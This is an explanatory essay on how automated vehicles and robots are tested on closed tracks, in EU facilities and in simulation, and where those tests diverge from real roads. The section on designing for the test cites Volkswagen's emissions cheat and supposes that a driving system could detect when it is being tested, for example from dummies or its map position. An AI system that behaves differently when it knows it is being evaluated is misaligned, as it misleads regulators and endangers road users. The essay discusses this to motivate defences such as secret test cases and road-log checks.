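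Other sites combine testing with production. Beijing's pilot plant takes a robot from raw materials through assembly, testing and packing in a little over a day, and can make 5,000 robots a year, according to China News Service. Shanghai opened a similar plant in July, with a capacity of 2,000. Tests at the end of a production line check that each robot matches its design. They are good at catching a loose cable or a badly calibrated joint, but they don't check whether the design is safe around people.

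### Publicly funded testing in Europe

The European Union helps pay for four networks of testing and experimentation facilities (TEFs). They cover manufacturing (AI-MATTERS), health care, farming and food, and cities. Each has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, half of it from an EU programme, and they have sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. The funding runs for five years from January 2023. A small company with a nearly finished robot can test it there on realistic equipment at a subsidised price. AI-MATTERS tests performance, robustness, compatibility with existing machines and compliance with safety rules.

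A TEF offers services that each customer chooses for its own product. FBK's press release at the launch, *Europe launches massive AI test facilities* (2023), likened the facilities to Euro NCAP's crash tests, but that comparison is generous because Euro NCAP puts every car through the same protocol and publishes star ratings.

A TEF report is not a conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets EU law. For most robots, the manufacturer carries out that check under EU machinery law, compiles the technical file and signs the declaration. The new Machinery Regulation, due to replace the current directive in January 2027, requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, to assess certain riskier products. These include machines in which self-evolving, machine-learning software performs a safety function. A humanoid that relies on learned balancing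 software to stop safely might belong in that group.

The AI Act also requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, which either the provider or a notified body carries out, depending on the system. The Act allows the facilities to provide "technical and scientific support to providers and notified bodies", in the wording quoted by the University of Žilina. The French laboratory LNE, which takes part in the programme, describes its services as preparation for the Act that can lead to CE marking.

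A manufacturer can therefore put a TEF's measurements in its technical file, and a notified body can take them into account. The report has no legal effect by itself under either law, so it does not authorise a sale, bind the notified body or relieve the manufacturer of responsibility. If a laboratory in the network is also a notified body for some products, its certificates have legal force because of that separate status.

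In a regulatory sandbox, companies test an AI system under the supervision of the authorities, and a TEF may supply the equipment and expertise. This supervision can help a company understand what the law requires before it applies for an assessment. But an assessor would still have no finished international standard for balancing robots when judging a humanoid's results.

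## How closely a closed facility matches real conditions

A machine that passes its tests at a closed facility can still fail in use, for four main reasons. The facility may differ from the place of use in layout, clutter or weather. The other road users may differ from real ones, because test crews use foam dummies and script their movements. The tests may contain a different mix of situations from ordinary traffic. The developers may have tuned the system to tests they knew in advance. Most of the evidence concerns cars.

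### Fitting recorded journeys onto a track

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how well a track's roads match real driving. Chen, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Proving Grounds for Self-Driving?*, scored Mcity, Uber's Almono site in Pittsburgh and K-City in South Korea. Their method works like this:

1. Take 976 recorded encounters between two vehicles in Ann Arbor, each lasting more than 10 seconds.
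2. Use a statistical model to cut each recording wherever the pattern of driving changes. This produced 4,126 short scenarios, and the team kept the 2,476 in which at least one vehicle's path was longer than 5 metres.
3. Treat the two vehicles' paths as one rigid shape, and slide and turn it across a map of the track until it fits the roads as well as possible.
4. Score the fit from 0 to 1 and average the scores. By the team's formula, a score of 0 means that the paths miss the nearest roads by about 2 metres or more on average.

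All three tracks scored about 0.85 for pairs of vehicles that crossed at a junction without affecting each other much. They scored lower when the two vehicles interacted strongly, because those paths need junctions of a particular shape. Mcity scored highest for these strong interactions, with its ramps, roundabouts and junctions at odd angles, while Almono consists mostly of square blocks.

| Track | Area | Overall score (Mcity = 1) | Score per acre (Mcity = 1) |
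|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity | 32 acres | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Almono | 42 acres | 0.986 | 0.751 |
| K-City | 88 acres | 0.994 | 0.362 |

The overall scores are practically equal. Mcity leads K-City by 0.6%, which is not meaningful because the team stopped refining its search once the result changed by less than 1%. The score per acre may be useful for comparing land purchases, but it does not make a test result more trustworthy.

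Chen and colleagues compared only the shapes of roads and ignored the number of lanes, road width, slopes, signals and weather. They tested no vehicles, so their method does not establish the "strong link" they claimed between results on a track and expected performance on the street. The recordings came from the town where Mcity stands, which may have favoured it. A large area of plain asphalt would probably score badly, although a crew can paint almost any junction on it.

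A company planning tests could still run its own road recordings through the software to find the encounters that fit nowhere on its track, then stage those elsewhere.

### From an Ohio track to country roads

DriveOhio, Ohio's state programme for new vehicle technology, wanted to know how automated driving systems cope in the countryside. For this project, a team tested a prototype first at the Transportation Research Center, a 4,500-acre proving ground, and then on public roads. The prototype ran on Apollo, a software platform for automated driving, and was a Level 3 system, meaning that a person must be ready to take over.

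*Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness* (Rampilla, Freistuhler and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that used soft targets and robotic platforms to check each function of a prototype Level-3 system, such as finding its position, following a car and getting through junctions. The researchers wanted to find the system's limits more than to see it pass. Those limits defined its operational design domain, and operators on the road used them as rules for when to switch the system on and off.

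Three vans drove 3,822 miles on three routes near Athens, Ohio, according to the *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024). The automated driving system drove 68.3% of that distance, about 2,600 miles, with a crew of three in each van and no safety incidents. But it disengaged often, especially near other traffic and pedestrians in small towns, and it sometimes had trouble starting up. Other drivers often broke the speed limit on country roads, while traffic in town sometimes moved more slowly than the system would have driven. The project team asked for better detection of large and small objects, and for maps that handle speed limits and road conditions better.

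Some of these problems are hard to find on a track, where staff can check every sign against the map in a day or two and hired drivers drive at scripted speeds. CDM Smith, the firm that managed the project, reports in *Building the Roadmap for Automated Driving Systems on U.S. Roads* that the routes also had dense tree canopies, unmarked pavement, weak satellite reception and animals.

The disengagements do not show that the track tests failed, however. Operators were following rules based on those tests, so some disengagements near pedestrians may have happened because the rules called for them. Students at Youngstown State University analysed the disengagements, but the project drew no conclusions about cause and effect, according to TRC Inc.'s *Rural ADS Project Update*. A future project could learn more by labelling each disengagement as predicted by the track tests, missed by them, or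 impossible to produce in any track test.

### One small car in four settings

Laboratory experiments can isolate causes better than a road trial can. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor courses and compared four ways of testing it:

- in simulation, where both the car and its surroundings are virtual
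- with the vehicle in the loop, where the real car moves but its software receives simulated sensor data
- in mixed reality, where the software receives real sensor data with virtual obstacles added
- physically, with real obstacles

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, which they had trained on 50 laps of the first room. The other was a set of separate modules that found obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. Neither system failed any run on an easy course with obstacles on the straights. The results on the harder courses varied greatly:

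| Test | Physical | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 failed | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 failed | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 failed | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

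In simulation, the camera system failed on a course that the real car completed every time, and the lidar system passed on one where the real car failed half its runs. With the camera system on the bend, the car's path differed from the physical one by 3.25 metres in simulation but 0.30 metres in mixed reality, on a course 4 metres across.

To find out why the lidar system failed, the researchers gave its planning software the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the system had failed to detect the obstacles properly, not to steer around them. A test that supplies these positions directly, as Mcity's did for its Lincoln, cannot reveal detection failures.

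The study's closest equivalent to moving from a track to a road was a test in an unfamiliar room. The camera system had completed all ten physical runs in the room where it was trained, but it failed every run in a second room with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a busier background. The lidar system was unaffected, probably because it measures distances and ignores colours and patterns. A camera-based car could likewise depend on the look of a familiar track, although three runs with a model car can't show how often that happens.

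The other samples are small too. If the lidar system had the same failure rate in simulation and in the room, there would be about a 4% chance of all four failures happening in the room. Two failures in eight and four in eight are too close to tell apart. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator's graphics were not fully realistic, which may have widened the gap.

### What 235 studies measured

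*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure the difference between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. About three quarters tried to reduce it. Only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

A more realistic picture doesn't necessarily make a test more accurate. Better simulated rain may not change how the car drives, while a delay of a few hundredths of a second can turn a near miss into a collision. The review recommends running matched simulated and physical tests and checking how often their verdicts differ. It also asks researchers to report false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails the physical test, separately from false alarms.

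The review compares simulation with reality rather than tracks with public roads, but its warning that physical tests provide evidence only for the conditions they include applies equally to tracks. Four in five of the studies released no code, data or other material, so outsiders would struggle to repeat them.

### How a foam pedestrian looks to radar

NHTSA and the Transportation Research Center checked how consistently two soft targets, an adult and a child mannequin, reflect radar. They sent a robotic cart with two car radars towards the mannequins on several days (Rossman, Kearns and colleagues, 2025, *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*).

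The mannequins' radar reflections varied moderately from one session to the next. The adult mannequin's reflections varied most when it faced towards or away from the radar and less when it stood side-on, while the child mannequin's varied in every position. Measurements of metal reference targets stayed consistent, so the variation came from the mannequins, not the equipment.

In most pedestrian tests under the US braking standard, FMVSS 127, the adult mannequin crosses side-on, which is the steadier view. In one test, it walks away along the lane, which is among the least steady views. A car near the limit of its ability might therefore pass one day and fail another. This supports car makers' complaint that a single failed run can reflect variation in the test. However, Rossman and colleagues did not test whether any car braked differently, and their mannequins were new and stood still.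 Mannequins that have been knocked apart and rebuilt many times could vary more.

Even a dummy that gives consistent results may misrepresent a person. If it reflects radar more strongly than a person does, cars will score better than they should. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, describes a project to build more realistic targets because such differences could cause unexpected reactions in real traffic. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured dummies and people in its laboratory in 2012 and found that height significantly affected the reflection, particularly in the 77 GHz band, so one adult dummy and one child dummy cannot represent everyone.

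A dummy that looks like a person to radar may not look like one to other sensors. Lidar uses infrared light, and fabric that matches the colour of ordinary clothes may reflect infrared quite differently. Clothing also affects cameras, as the braking tests with reflective strips showed. Movement is another problem. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), which presents a set of simulated pedestrian and cyclist tests, gives the unrealistic movement of physical dummies as one reason to use simulation.

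Euro NCAP requires the laboratory to check its dummy car against a detailed specification at the start of each test series. A quick radar check of pedestrian mannequins before every session would also be sensible, because they varied so much between sessions.

### Drivers who follow a script and drivers who react

Unlike real drivers, who adjust to one another, a scripted road user cannot react to the tested vehicle. A cautious automated driving system may therefore slow early and avoid the danger the test was meant to create, as Waymo's did.

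Researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai have tried to reproduce this on a track. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video2Track*, describe a system that turns a filmed encounter into a physical test:

1. An AI model watches the video and describes the road layout, what each vehicle did and which one went first.
2. Software searches a map of the track for a place where two vehicles can make the same manoeuvres.
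3. A second model, trained on recorded traffic, generates a starting path and speed for each vehicle.
4. During the test, a computer adjusts the other car's path as the tested vehicle responds, and sends it new instructions over a 5G link.

The computer adjusts the other car's speed to keep a chosen gap between the times when the two vehicles reach the point where their paths cross. Suppose the tested vehicle is 20 metres from that point at 10 m/s and the other car is 36 metres away at 12 m/s. They would arrive after 2 and 3 seconds, a gap of 1 second. If the tested vehicle slows to 8 m/s, it would arrive after 2.5 seconds, so the other car must slow to about 10.3 m/s to restore the gap.

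The track versions came close to the videos. In a cut-in, the smallest gap was 1.90 seconds on video and 1.83 on the track. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, it was 2.91 seconds on video and 2.60 on the track. When the researchers aimed for gaps of 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds in the left turn, the measured gaps averaged 2.24, 3.19, 3.54 and 5.09 seconds over five runs.

Tian and colleagues also report that the software converted 78.6% of the filmed encounters correctly, compared with 46.4% for an earlier method. That result comes from a simulator map, not the track, and judging by the percentages, the sample could have been as small as 28 encounters. The track tests covered only two types of encounter, with one other car.

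The system can also minimize the gap between the vehicles. In that mode, the smallest gap in the cut-in averaged 0.48 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds for a car that followed a preset script. This makes the test harder but not necessarily more realistic, because few real drivers keep adjusting their speed to stay on a near-collision course. Testers should therefore say whether they were reproducing an encounter or looking for a failure.

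When the other car in a test follows a script, two vehicles being compared face the same movements but may end up in quite different danger. A car that reacts to the vehicle being tested can put both in the same danger, though it may have to behave differently with each.

### When the mix of situations changes the ranking

In *Mercedes-Benz shares its approach to proving ground testing for automated vehicles* (Iggulden, 2023), Nils Katzorke of Mercedes-Benz says that the world has more than 64 million kilometres of road and that no track can simulate every condition on them. Engineers therefore have to choose which conditions to test, and they mostly choose difficult ones. Their choice can change how safe a system looks and even which of two systems looks safer.

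Suppose system A crashes in 1% of hard cut-ins and 0.01% of easy ones, while system B crashes in 0.5% of hard cut-ins and 0.05% of easy ones. Hard cut-ins make up 80% of the runs on a track but only 2% of those on the road:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million cut-ins, track mix | 8,020 | 4,100 |
| Crashes per million cut-ins, road mix | 298 | 590 |

System B looks about twice as safe on the track but crashes about twice as often on the road. Testers can avoid this error by reporting results separately for each level of difficulty and weighting them by how often each level occurs in traffic, but they can do this only for situations they have thought of and counted.

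Variety in test cases is still a common concern. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 researchers and practitioners and listed more diverse rare cases among seven unmet needs. Most respondents worked at research institutes, so the survey is weaker evidence of what companies' own test teams have already solved.

### Designing for the test

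When test scenarios are public, developers work on those first, and they may do so without intending to game the tests. Pedestrian braking earned top ratings in daylight tests but had no measurable benefit on unlit roads.

Developers can also easily train a system on the test equipment itself. *Augmented Reality based Simulated Data (ARSim) with multi-view consistency* (2024) describes about 51,000 artificial scenes for training camera software to detect Euro NCAP's adult, child, bicycle and motorbike dummies. The scenes cover 21 scenarios from the Euro NCAP guidelines. The developers already had 2.2 million real scenes containing more than six million people. This isn't deceptive, and the extra training may not make the software worse at detecting people. But software trained to recognise the dummies could improve a car's test results without making the car safer on the road.

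Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of vehicles designed to behave differently during a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars could detect an official emissions test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, since a car on laboratory rollers drives without turning. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

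An ADS could recognise a test even more easily, because it tracks its exact position on a map and foam figures on flat sleds are rare outside tests. There is no public evidence that a driverless car company has exploited this. Companies are more likely to tune their systems to the test without intending to cheat, which is harder to prevent because it breaks no rule.

### Surprise tests and checks on the road

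The simplest remedy is to keep the exact numbers secret. Testers publish the range of speeds, gaps and positions, then choose test cases that the maker has not seen. FMVSS 127 and the European rules both leave such choices to the authority. How well this works depends on how much of the range the system handles badly:

| Share of the range in which the system fails | Chance of passing 10 random cases | Chance of passing 30 random cases |
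|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% |

Choosing test values at random is a good way to expose a system that works only in the published examples, but it will usually miss failures that occur only in a narrow set of conditions. It also cannot expose failures outside the range the values are drawn from, so testers should vary the target's appearance and the surroundings as well as the numerical settings.

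Keeping test cases secret makes it harder for makers to know what the law requires and for buyers to compare cars fairly. An authority could publish in advance the range of possible cases and how it will draw from them, test every car in a round on the same secret set, and release that set afterwards. The next round would need a new set.

Checks on the road are the strongest protection against deliberate cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University first measured Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving the cars with portable equipment, after laboratory tests had missed the problem for years. The European Union later made road tests part of emissions approval. Crash records serve the same purpose for an automated driving system, but they accumulate slowly.

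A regulator could check a track result sooner by comparing it with logs from ordinary driving. A fleet passes thousands of pedestrians a day, and its logs record when each car began to slow down. If the cars brake noticeably earlier for the foam pedestrian on the track than for real people in similar positions, the track result overstates how well they respond to pedestrians on the road. The regulator would need access to the logs and a way to confirm that the cars on the track and on the road run the same software.

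### What a track can do that other tests cannot

Track tests are still worth running despite these mismatches, because the alternatives have worse gaps. For example, Tian and colleagues five times staged a left turn in which two vehicles reached the same spot an average of 0.84 seconds apart, which no one could responsibly do on a public street.

A simulator might get the physics wrong. For a model car, simulation overestimated the distance travelled by 30% and underestimated the radius of left turns by 45%. Track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors, so these particular errors cannot arise. Katzorke expected manufacturers to keep needing physical tests, partly because trustworthy simulation methods did not yet exist.

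Developers can also use track runs to check a simulator, as Waymo does, but comparing only the total number of failures can be misleading. In 13 matched runs of the model car's camera system on the three courses, the simulator produced five failures and the real car three, none of them in the same run. The totals alone make the simulator look slightly pessimistic, even though it predicted none of the real failures.

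A comparison between simulation and track tests is valid only for the conditions tested. A team that relies on simulation for wet roads at night should therefore run some of its matched track tests at night on a wet track.
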